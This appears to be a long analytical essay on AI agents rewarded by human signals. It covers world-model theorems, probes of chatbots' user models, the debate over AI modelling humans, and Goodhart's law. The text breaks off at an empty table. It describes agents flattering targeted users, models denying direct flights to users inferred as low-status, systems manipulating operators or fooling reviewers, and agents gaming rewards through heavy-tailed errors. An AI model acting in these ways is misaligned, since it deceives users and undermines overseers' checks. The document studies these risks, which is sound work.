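An agent that sorts users badly gets lower ratings than one that doesn't sort them. Flattery raises a user's rating by 0.6 if the user likes it and lowers the rating by 0.4 otherwise, so it raises the expected rating only when the probability that the user likes flattery is above 40%. If only 2% of users like flattery, the agent needs evidence that is about 33 times as likely to come from one of them as from anyone else. A classifier that catches 90% of the users who like flattery but wrongly flags 5% of the others would lower the average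 rating to about 0.781. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, the average would rise to about 0.797.

An agent doesn't need a variable labelled "likes flattery" to sort its users. A network that produces compliments whenever a message contains certain turns of phrase has in effect sorted them. In an experiment with simulated users, chatbots learned to single out a minority of 2%. How much an agent gains from sorting depends on the mix of people. If the two groups were the same size, the best uniform policy would earn 0.65 and the tailored one 0.85.

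### One user over several months

An agent rewarded for improving resting heart rate or sleep benefits from forecasting how each person will respond, because these signals change slowly and the same advice affects people differently. HeartSteps includes a rudimentary forecast of this kind in its dosage variable, a running count of past prompts that stands in for how tired the user is of suggestions.

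Silver and Sutton suggest a much richer design, in which the agent could have a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions, including the reward. In their example, a health assistant considers recommending a local gym or a health podcast. The world model predicts how the user's heart rate or sleep might change after each recommendation, and what she and the assistant will say to each other later. The agent compares the predictions, picks an action and corrects the model when its predictions turn out wrong.

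As an invented example, suppose the assistant's model gives a 20% chance that the user will go to the gym regularly, which would lower her resting heart rate by 4 beats a minute, and a 70% chance that she will listen to the podcast, which would lower it by 0.5. The expected drops are 0.8 and 0.35, so the assistant recommends the gym. Now suppose she has mentioned that she hates exercising in front of strangers, and the chance of regular visits is really 5%. The gym's expected drop is then 0.2, and the podcast is the better choice. The model therefore needs to include how she feels about exercising in public, even though the reward is based on her heart rate.

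An agent rewarded for exam results benefits more directly from knowing what a pupil believes. Suppose a pupil thinks the Spanish word *embarazada* means "embarrassed", when it means "pregnant". A tutor that only counts errors can predict that she will get that question wrong again. One that represents her mistaken belief can also predict that she will misread a story containing the word, and can correct the belief. Reported satisfaction also depends on beliefs, because people judge a reply against what they expected and wanted.

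Predicting what a user will say next week is the part of the proposal closest to a theory of mind, but software might do this from patterns in her past messages, without a separate model of her beliefs. Silver and Sutton describe a world model as one possible way to ground an agent's thinking in the external world, so they leave open whether a successful agent needs one, a question that several theorems address.

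### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that making a model is a necessary part of controlling a system. In their setup, the system is in some state S, the regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. They define success as making the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

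H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as outcomes become more varied.

For the proof, suppose that a regulator sometimes acts to get outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same state. Shifting probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one lowers the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore gets a single outcome in each state, and the simplest one takes a single action in each state. Its actions are then a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system.

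That is a very weak sense of "model". If an app insulted every user and got one star every time, its ratings would have zero entropy. Its action would be a function of the user's state, though a constant one, so it would count as a good regulator and a model of its users. A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) makes the same objection with a regulator that keeps the streets reliably full of garbage. Another commenter replies that "regulator" here means something that keeps an output regular, and that Conant and Ashby never equated this with producing good results. That is fair, and steadiness is the right goal for a system that controls body temperature, but a system that earns ratings should aim for high ratings rather than steady ones.

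Wentworth repaired the theorem by splitting the information into two parts. The regulator first sees data about the system and stores what it needs in a limited memory. Later it gets a further input, which determines its task, and must act from memory. If any difference in what the data implied about the system would change the best action in at least one possible task, the memory must hold everything the data revealed about the system.

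How much an agent must retain about a person depends on how varied its tasks are. Consider an assistant that watches a user for a month, keeps notes and then has to answer her requests from those notes. It has to record only her bedtime if she only ever asks for a bedtime reminder, but far more if she might ask about anything from her diet to a quarrel with her sister.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take a looser approach in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They note that artificial life research has produced many systems that do a task with apparently no model, but argue that an observer can still interpret a successful regulator as having one. This approach is more general, but a model that exists in an observer's interpretation gives little information about what the agent has learned.

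### Agents that cope with changed conditions

The umbrella seller needed the demand curve only when costs changed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turn this kind of observation into a theorem. Their agent makes one decision, and a network of causes determines how good the decision turns out to be. Someone then intervenes on the network, for example by forcing one variable to a fixed value, and the agent must choose well under the new conditions. Its regret δ is the reward it gives up by not choosing perfectly:

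δ = (expected reward of the best policy) − (expected reward of the agent's policy)

They prove that if the regret is zero under all such interventions and all random mixtures of them, the agent's choices almost always determine the entire causal network behind the reward, including its probabilities. If the regret is small, the choices determine an approximate network whose errors grow in proportion to δ, though weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret.

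The flattery example shows how choices can reveal this information. Suppose the agent can't tell the two types apart, and an observer knows the ratings but not how many users like flattery. The observer replaces a random fraction m of the users with flattery-lovers, tells the agent, and repeats this with larger fractions. The agent should switch from candour to flattery when flattery-lovers reach 40% of all users. If it switches at m = 38.8%, then 2% of the original users liked flattery, because 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.388 = 0.40. If it switches at 33.3%, the original share was 10%. An agent that always switches at the right point must contain information that determines the original share.

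This theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the variables that determine the reward. The umbrella seller fits that assumption if each customer has a fixed maximum she would pay, but not if a low price this week leads customers to wait for the next sale. The theorem therefore leaves out pupils who learn and users who get fitter, which are most of the cases Silver and Sutton have in mind. According to its title, a follow-up cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) obtains the result "even under mediation", meaning when the decision does affect those variables.

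### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose actions change its environment one step at a time. For each state s and action a, the environment's transition model gives the probability P that each state s′ comes next. The theorem assumes that there are a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change and that the agent sees which state it is in.

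The agent accepts goals, which can be sequences of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and n is called the goal depth. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability, so δ is now a proportional failure rate. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can question such an agent can estimate each transition probability from its choices, with an error of at most

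√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses bets. Suppose a rested user goes for a walk after 30% of prompts. The agent chooses between two goals for the next 100 prompts that it sends when she is rested: she walks at most r times, or more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of them. When r is 10, "more than r" is the safer bet, and when r is 60, "at most r" is. A competent agent changes its bet at around r = 30, so the switching point gives an estimate of the probability. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a maximum error in this estimate of about 0.22 at a depth of 11, 0.07 at 101 and 0.02 at 1,001.

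The result does not hold for a short-sighted agent, one whose goals all concern the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent of this kind can choose its actions without containing the transition probabilities. To get the user to walk right now, it only needs to rank a prompt above silence. It makes the same choice whether the chances of a walk with and without a prompt are 31% and 30% or 90% and 10%. Oralytics is a contextual bandit, so it is short-sighted in roughly this way.

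They also ran a test in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result is encouraging, but an environment with 20 states is far simpler than a week of one person's life.

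### Randomness and hidden states

Many real agents choose partly at random, and no assistant sees a person's full state. It sees a pulse, a few messages and some taps on a screen. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases. For an agent that randomises, the bound on the error becomes

√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

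Here n is the number of trials in the bet, which requires goals of depth 2n + 1. With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 100 trials, the maximum error is about 0.074, compared with 0.048 at the same depth for an agent that doesn't randomise. The proof also requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that flipped a coin over every bet would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing.

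Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent can't fully see the state, and even when it sees nothing useful. This is possible because the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states, and an agent that already knows the odds can pick the likelier of two bets about something it never observes. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, an optimal agent may not need to know the hidden world.

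A reward made from a human signal sets a goal about an observation, such as "the user reports 8 out of 10", rather than about a hidden state, such as "the user is satisfied". An agent can be very good at producing reports of 8 while containing only as much information about satisfaction as helps it predict the reports.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what agents must remember when the goals do concern observations. His agent bets on whether something observable will happen after a given series of actions, and the requirement is only that it does well on average. If the true probability is m away from one half and the agent puts probability w on the wrong bet, it loses this share of the success it could have had:

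4mw / (1 + 2m)

Suppose a user accepts a suggested run 80% of the time after a week of good sleep and 20% of the time after a bad one. Here m is 0.3, so the agent loses 0.75w. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two cases, it has to bet the same way in both. When the cases are equally common, w then averages one half and the loss averages 37.5%. An agent that loses less than that must retain some information about how the user slept. Nayebi also shows that low regret doesn't determine the hidden transition probabilities here, because different hidden processes can produce identical observations.

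### When part of the environment is a person

If an assistant can achieve many different long-term goals that involve one user, these results suggest that its policy must contain something like a forecast of how that user responds. An agent that maximises one signal, such as a shop's sales, has only one goal, so the goal-based theorems don't apply to it, however well it performs. The assistants that Silver and Sutton describe come closer to meeting the theorems' conditions, because users can set them varied goals that take months, such as getting fitter and learning Spanish.

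The assumptions fit people poorly, though. The proof by bets requires the agent to return the environment to the same state repeatedly, with the same probabilities each time, but a user's response to the hundredth prompt differs from her response to the first. Including the number of past prompts in her state could keep the probabilities fixed, but then she could never return to an earlier state, and the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other. The agent also can't bring a user back from the state she enters by deleting the app. Nayebi's result on memory is easier to apply because it starts from whatever has happened so far and concerns the next few steps.

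Even a perfect transition model would not be a theory of mind. Suppose that 60% of users go for a walk if the app prompts them and 40% do if it stays silent. It might be that 40% would walk in any case, 20% walk only when prompted, and the rest never walk. It could also be that 60% walk only when prompted and the other 40% walk only when not prompted. Both populations give the same probabilities, but in the second a prompt stops 40% of users from walking, while in the first it stops no one.

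Nayebi proves that, except in special cases, knowing the effect of each action doesn't determine what would have happened to the same person under a different action. Richens and colleagues also note that when two things are present at the same moment, such as a user's worry and her poor sleep, nearly any set of transition probabilities is compatible with either one causing the other. An agent could therefore achieve its goals in an unchanged environment without information about which causes which.

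They also limit what their theorem establishes about the agent. It shows that a policy encodes a model, in the sense that someone could extract one from its choices, but not that the agent uses the model to plan or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. An agent may also model people in detail even if no theorem applies to it. Much of the text used to train language models is about people. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that the training text describes events, actions and their consequences at length, so learning to predict the next word can also teach a model how the world responds to actions.

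An agent built on a language model therefore starts with a good deal of information about how people react, and researchers have found information about individual users inside trained chatbots. The reward only has to make it worthwhile for such an agent to use the information it already has, not teach it about people from nothing. In the flattery example, a gain of 0.012 might be far too small to teach an agent what flattery-lovers are like, but enough to make an agent that can already recognise them treat them differently.

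## What do trained systems learn about their users, and is that a danger?

Recommender systems, the software that picks films, songs or products for each person, can build user models from behaviour alone. In a common design, the system gives every user and every film a list of numbers, called a vector, and predicts a rating from the two lists:

predicted rating = u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + …

The u's are the user's numbers and the f's are the film's. Suppose Ana's vector is (2, 1), Ben's is (0.5, 2) and a film's is (2, 0.2). The formula predicts that Ana would give the film 4.2 out of 5 and Ben 1.4. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the predictions match the ratings people gave. The first number in each vector may end up high for romantic films and for people who like them, even though no one gave the system a definition of romance.

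Real vectors are much longer, and most of their entries have no obvious meaning to a person. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces* (2023) connected such vectors to a language model, which turned a user's numbers into a written profile of their preferences. Other recommenders start from a written profile, which a user can read and correct. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) edited such profiles and found that each edit shifted the language model's internal representation of the user smoothly in one direction.

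The representation was a poor guide to what people liked, though. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), got users' tastes right 44.9% of the time. Always guessing the most common taste would have done better, at 53.0%. The model had grouped people by the wording of their profiles.

### Reading a user's age from a chatbot

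At the start of a conversation, a chatbot usually has only what the user types. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for traces of the user inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or social status, which produced 13,900 conversations. They then added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and recorded the 5,120 activations at that point. Each probe computes

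probability = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀)

where the x's are the activations, the θ's are weights that training sets, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used it, Chen and colleagues pushed the activations towards one group or its opposite while the model answered 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then tried to match the two answers to their groups.

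| Attribute | Probe accuracy on conversations held back from training | Answer pairs GPT-4 matched correctly after the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 100% |
| Social status | 97% | 97% |

A user would want to know about some of the changes. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user's status set to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

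Nineteen people then used a version of the chatbot that displayed these estimates. After six messages, the display was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. One man found that he was listed as a woman and that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The estimate was wrong about his gender, but it correctly showed what the chatbot assumed, which matters more for predicting how the chatbot will treat someone.

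### How much the words give away

The probe accuracies are weaker evidence of a user model than they look. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short runs of text from the same conversations, without the chatbot's activations, and it scored 92% to 98%, about the same as the probes. The language models playing the users had instructions to make each conversation reflect the attribute, so a probe would do well on this data whether or not the chatbot had worked anything out about the user. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model. This objection doesn't apply to the editing results, because a text classifier can't change the chatbot's answers.

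Other probing studies also gave models strong clues. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández gave several models short introductions from users, some of which stated the person's demographic group. Their probes reached 100% accuracy within the first half of each model's layers.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes of this kind work on ordinary conversations. They used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo-3. Since nobody knew who the real users were, they asked each model multiple-choice questions about the person in the conversation, on 13 attributes from income to trust in AI, and tested whether the probes could predict its answers. The scores below are averages across the possible answers (macro-F1), and 1 is perfect.

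| Probe trained on | Tested on stated clues | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated clues | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.39 to 0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.58 to 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.72 |

A probe trained on sentences stating a user's group was nearly useless on people who hadn't stated theirs. Probes trained on natural conversations did much better, but their score of 0.7 measures agreement with the model's own answers about the user, not how often those answers were true.

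Holmov and colleagues also built a tool for editing the model's estimates of the user. It compresses the activations into 128 numbers and writes them into a second copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. They trained the tool until the copy answered questions about the user the same way the original did. Shifting those 128 numbers changed Llama's answers about the user 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size.

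That is partly by design, because the tool was trained to control exactly these answers. The tool was also imprecise, since editing one attribute changed the answers about the others 37% of the time. The changes in behaviour are more telling. Lowering the estimate of a user's income led to cheaper travel suggestions, and changing the estimate of a user's intentions affected how often Llama refused harmful requests.

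A model might also react to clues about a user without first inferring who the user is. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) identifies one direction in model activations linked to gender and another linked to race. Removing the gender direction from Mistral reduced gender-stereotyped content without changing race-stereotyped content. In Qwen3 the effects were harder to separate, and content tied to race and age fell together. The paper does not claim that the model infers a user's identity before it produces the stereotype, though this hardly matters to a user who gets the stereotyped answer.

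There is good evidence that ordinary chatbots carry information about their users that changes their replies, but much weaker evidence about how accurate that information is. The models in these experiments are also small, and the evidence for the largest models is mostly behavioural. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 study from Transluce, a research group, which found that frontier models change their behaviour according to who the user seems to be and rarely mention doing so.

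### Knowledge from text and knowledge from reward

Much of this information probably comes from pretraining, when a language model learns to predict human-written text. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) reduced each vector from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, a model that turns text into vectors, to a single number. Those numbers identified which of two situations was better for the people in them 73.7% of the time. An older model, BERT-large, got 74.6% after training on thousands of examples of the task. Freire and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn what is good for people without being rewarded for it.

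Text also reveals a good deal about its author. *Language Models Model Us* reported that GPT-3.5-turbo could accurately infer the demographics of essay writers from their essays alone. But that model had already been trained on human feedback, so the result doesn't show whether it learned to do this from text or from the feedback.

Different models also seem to represent users in similar ways. Holmov and colleagues fitted a simple rotation that mapped user vectors from one model to another. When the two models had disagreed about a user, the second model's estimate changed to match the first's 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. Three organisations trained these models separately, so the most likely explanation is the human text the models had in common, though asking every model the same questions may also have made them look more alike.

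None of these studies compared a model before and after training on user signals, so we can only infer how much such training adds to what a model knows about its users. Recommenders show that a system can start with no knowledge of its users and learn about them from signals. A chatbot starts out knowing much more, but reward can still teach it facts that no text contains, such as how quickly users of a particular app tire of its prompts.

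An agent trained only on experience would have to learn all of this by interacting with people. Suppose one wording of a prompt gets a user to walk 30% of the time and another 40% of the time. The agent would need to send each wording about 350 times to detect that difference reliably, but the tooth-brushing trial had only 140 decisions per person. The agent would have to pool data from many users, or take a year or more to learn something that a language model might have guessed from its training text. On the other hand, it would not begin with the stereotypes in that text. Holmov and colleagues found that the average user vector in their three models corresponded to a middle-income European man, though the conversations they used probably influenced that.

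### The case for avoiding human models

AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether it is wise to build systems that know so much about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued that researchers should put more effort into advanced AI that doesn't rely on human models. By human models, they meant models of human thinking and of people's approval, choices and other expressions of what they want. They distinguished these from what people would want after proper reflection.

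Their main argument is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI models people. When a powerful system that doesn't model people designs a city's transport network, a design that looks good to the planners probably is good. A system that does model people may have learned what planners approve of, so their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Then 45% of all designs are good and approved and 10% are bad and approved, so an approved design has an 82% chance of being good. Now suppose the system has learned how to make bad designs look good, and reviewers approve 80% of those too. The chance falls to 53%, barely better than the 50% chance without any review. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system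 to a pupil who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject.

Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely, because engineers who keep rejecting designs and adjusting the system until one passes may select a version that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system and not throughout its training.

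They also worry about bugs, because a small error is enough to make a system with a good psychological model of people use that model against them, by hiding what it does or manipulating its operators. A flipped sign in the objective is worse if the objective concerns what people care about. Later that year, OpenAI reported that a code change had reversed the reward while the company was training a language model on people's ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else. The team was asleep until the training had finished. The same bug in a system trained to solve puzzles would have made it bad at puzzles.

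Two of their concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed people might end up with goal-directed parts of its own. They think human models increase the second risk only slightly.

They do not claim these arguments settle the matter. They admit that it is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want, and that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever wrote them.

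### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher now at DeepMind, accepted much of the reasoning but rejected the conclusion. He argued that people want only a few of the enormous number of ways an AI could behave. Each bit of information about what they want halves the possibilities, so 20 bits pick out one behaviour in about a million. A system with enough of this information to be very useful therefore understands people well, and a system without it can be only so useful. Developers who avoided human models would end up with weaker products than their competitors. In Shah's view, research on avoiding human models would matter mainly if one group had a large lead or if governments coordinated very strongly.

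In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah discussed how developers oversee AI systems. They can give a system feedback on its results or on how it reached them. Feedback on the process lets people catch bad methods early, but it also teaches the system a lot about the people giving the feedback. Shah said he had not appreciated this drawback before the conversation. He still wanted process feedback, because a system without it must find its own way of reasoning, which may be very hard for anyone to understand.

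By the end, Garrabrant and Shah both thought that an overseer has trouble telling whether a system is modelling people or manipulating them. It is easier to check whether a system meant to do physics has started modelling people. Both also expected that limiting an AI to science and engineering, with no human models, probably wouldn't work. Garrabrant still thought the plan deserved attention because he was pessimistic about the alternatives, while Shah expected oversight of systems with human models to work reasonably well. Shah added that leaving out human models gives little protection once a system is far more capable than humans, since it could learn about people quickly if it had a reason to.

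### Grounded rewards in this dispute

Shah also argued that how much an agent learns about people depends mainly on its task and much less on the source of its feedback. He guessed that feedback on the process might increase what a physics system learns about people tenfold, though he said he had made that number up. For a sales or marketing system it might add 1%, because the system has to learn about people anyway.

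Silver and Sutton's proposal changes the source of the feedback. An agent searching for a stronger steel loses most of its reason to learn about people when a tensile test replaces human raters, but an agent maximising sales keeps almost all of that reason when sales figures replace them. Both rewards are grounded and avoid human prejudgement, but only the tensile test comes close to what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

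Agents trained on human signals could have the drawbacks of both approaches. They learn about people, which worried Garrabrant. If the reward measures only results, they also lack the feedback on their methods that Shah was relying on. Developers could add such feedback, but Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement counts against it.

One modest precaution, based on the audit argument, is to keep one good measure out of the reward. User satisfaction, for example, can't serve as an independent check on a system that was rewarded for it. A conversation with a Spanish speaker could test what a pupil learned from a tutor trained on exam results, and a yearly medical could check the results of a fitness agent trained on watch data.

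Kumar and Garrabrant also suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Silver's company reportedly plans to train in a simulated world with no human data, which is a similar approach, though nothing suggests that safety is the reason. The similarity would end once the agent started earning rewards from real users.

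### Understanding people and caring about them

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that an agent won't necessarily treat people well just because it has a good model of them. If you see a man called Ahmed queue for an ice cream and get one, you learn what he wants and how to get an ice cream yourself, but that doesn't make you want Ahmed to have one. Hunters and soldiers, for example, work out what their targets are thinking in order to kill them.

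Most people react to others with some sympathy and a wish to fit in, which Byrnes thinks comes from an innate part of the brain's reward system. An agent rewarded for heart rates or sales has no such part, so it could learn to be kind only when that earns it more reward. If cooperating earns the most reward in 95% of situations, he sees no reason to expect the agent to cooperate in the other 5%.

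Byrnes makes an exception for today's chatbots, whose friendliness he counts as some evidence about how they will behave. Pretraining turns what a model has read directly into what it does, so a chatbot that has read many polite replies will write polite replies without any reward. An agent that learns from experience observes people being polite, but would copy them only if that had been rewarded. Byrnes therefore doesn't count friendliness as evidence for the agents that Silver and Sutton describe. The distinction is less sharp for an agent that starts as a language model and then trains for a long time on user signals, and it is uncertain how much of its original manner would survive.

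Byrnes argues from analogies with people and from how the algorithms work, and he offers no experiment with the kind of agent he fears. His narrower point, that what an agent knows doesn't determine how it will use that knowledge, already fits the chatbots. An estimate that a user was poor led one model to suggest cheaper trips and another to deny that direct flights existed. He thinks an agent would care about other people if its reward function made their welfare matter to it in its own right, as the human reward function apparently does. He has worked on this for years and says he does not yet know how to write such a function.

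## What happens to a human signal when an agent optimises it hard?

An agent can do a person a lot of good even if its reward doesn't include her welfare, as long as the signal it maximises rises and falls with it. The easiest ways to raise a fitness user's readings, such as more walking and earlier nights, are also good for her. Problems tend to come later, when the agent has used these up and the remaining ways to raise the readings are less likely to be good for her.

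In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (the Garrabrant who argued against human models) divided Goodhart's law into four forms. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives short definitions of all four. Each applies to human signals:

- **Regressional.** The signal equals the goal plus some error. A watch sometimes counts lying still as sleep, so the nights with the best readings include some good nights and some ordinary ones that the watch got wrong.
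- **Extremal.** The signal tracks the goal in the usual range but not far outside it. Among ordinary people a lower resting heart rate usually means a fitter heart, but a rate of 35 in someone who never exercises is a reason to see a doctor.
- **Causal.** The signal and the goal go together, but raising the signal doesn't raise the goal. Pupils who know more Spanish get better marks. Drilling them in the format of the questions also improves their marks, and they learn no Spanish from it.
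- **Adversarial.** Someone with other aims games the signal. A salesman paid on monthly sales can get a friendly customer to order in March and return the goods in April, and an agent rewarded for monthly sales could do the same.

One trick can belong to two forms. Beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, lower the heart rate a watch records without making the wearer fitter (causal), and an overdose slows the heart dangerously (extremal). Exams also have an adversarial form, since pupils with strong enough reasons to do well may cheat, an example from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023). An agent can also raise a signal by changing what the person wants, but none of these forms requires that.

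### How much of a good reading is luck

The regressional form is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose a sleep agent tries many plans and ranks them by the watch's reading, s, which is the plan's true benefit U plus an error ε:

s = U + ε

Assume that U and ε are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean zero and variances σ_U² and σ_ε². The variance measures how widely the values spread. To find the benefit we should expect from a plan with reading s, split U into a part proportional to s and a remainder W:

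U = b·s + W, where b = σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_ε²)

The covariance of U and s is σ_U², and the variance of s is σ_U² + σ_ε², so this value of b leaves W uncorrelated with s. With normal variables like these, uncorrelated also means independent. The reading therefore carries no information about W, which still averages zero, and the expected benefit is

E[U | s] = s·σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_ε²)

Suppose the benefit has a variance of 1 and a plan has a reading of 3. If the noise variance is also 1, the plan's expected benefit is 1.5. If the noise variance is 4, the expected benefit is only 0.6, and the other four-fifths of the reading is, on average, noise.

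*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a slightly more general version of this formula and points out that under it a higher signal always means a higher expected benefit, even though some of the agent's effort goes into finding lucky errors. So if benefit falls while the signal rises, either the noise isn't normally distributed or another form of Goodhart's law is involved.

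*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional form of Goodhart's law is the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the amount by which to shrink each reading toward the prior mean. Shrinking can change which plan the agent chooses when some readings are noisier than others. For example, if true benefits and noise are normally distributed, and true benefits have mean 0 and variance 1, a plan that scores 2 on hospital equipment (noise variance 1) has an expected benefit of 1.0. A plan that scores 3 on a watch (noise variance 4) has an expected benefit of only 0.6, but an agent that compares raw readings would choose it.

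Repeating the measurement also helps. If the plan's benefit is the same every night, averaging four nights cuts the noise variance from 4 to 1, and an average reading of 3 then implies an expected benefit of 1.5. But if the user is an insomniac who lies still, the watch records the stillness as sleep every night, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

### Errors that are occasionally huge

Watches and people sometimes produce very large errors, which almost never happen with a normal distribution. Suppose a watch measures sleep perfectly, except that one day in a thousand the user leaves it on the bedside table and the software records ten extra hours. Her true sleep varies by about an hour around her usual amount. The agent looks only at nights with readings above some threshold, to learn what made them good.

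| Lowest reading the agent accepts (hours above usual) | Average true sleep on those nights (hours above usual) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.06 |

Raising the threshold to 2 hours selects nights when she slept better. At 4 hours, the watch was on the table for about 97% of the qualifying nights, and she slept much as usual on those nights. An agent that learned from her highest readings would learn to get her to take the watch off.

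Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values stay fairly common. If the error is independent of the benefit and its tail is sufficiently heavier, then as the bar rises the average benefit of whatever passes it falls back to the overall average. All that selection achieves nothing. If the error's tail is thin enough and the benefit has no upper limit, the average benefit grows without limit instead. (The watch's error never exceeds ten hours, so it isn't strictly heavy-tailed, and a bar well above ten would start to find good nights again. A heavy tail always has a bigger error in reserve.)

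*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar result from the same simple model. If the signal's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the signal and the goal are negatively correlated where the signal is highest.

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

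KL = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where Q(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x and P(x) is the trained model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that a heavy tail defeats this penalty. Suppose the chance that one of the original model's answers earns a reward above t is 1/t², for any t above 1, which makes the average reward 2. A new model behaves the same way, except that 1% of the time it gives an answer worth more than 1,000, which the original did once in a million answers. Its average reward is about 22 and its KL divergence about 0.08. If it goes for answers worth more than a million instead, once in 100,000 answers, the average is again about 22 and the divergence is only 0.00015. So the penalty shrinks to almost nothing, though the rare answers may have earned their reward entirely by error.

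Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers, for heavy tails. The scores mostly followed roughly a bell curve. They also searched for text that scored unusually high, but the best they found was so unlikely that using it 1% of the time would require 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models but is little evidence about sales. They warn that heavy tails are common in the real world and that future rewards may have them.

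Some human signals have an upper limit, such as hours of sleep per day or exam marks. Likes, visits and sales have no such limit, and a handful of posts or products often take a large share of the total, so I expect heavy tails to matter most for these signals.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem. The tooth-brushing app's cap of 180 on each session does this, and so does the logarithm that HeartSteps applies to step counts. The cap has to apply to each reward. If designers limit only the average, a policy can reach that limit through rare, enormous errors and otherwise be no more useful than before.

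### What the reward leaves out

A designer who distrusts one signal will want to add others. This reduces noise if the signals' errors are independent, as repeated measurement does. If the signals all come from one watch with a loose strap and share the same error, averaging them doesn't reduce that error.

Adding signals also doesn't help with anything that none of them measures. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose reward covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. In the paper's example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention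 and limited screen space.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement because they are easier to measure. As the agent shifts resources towards them, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes stand at 5. The reward rises throughout, so the agent continues past this point until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero, for a total of 14.1.

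| Attributes in the reward | Final total value |
|---|---|
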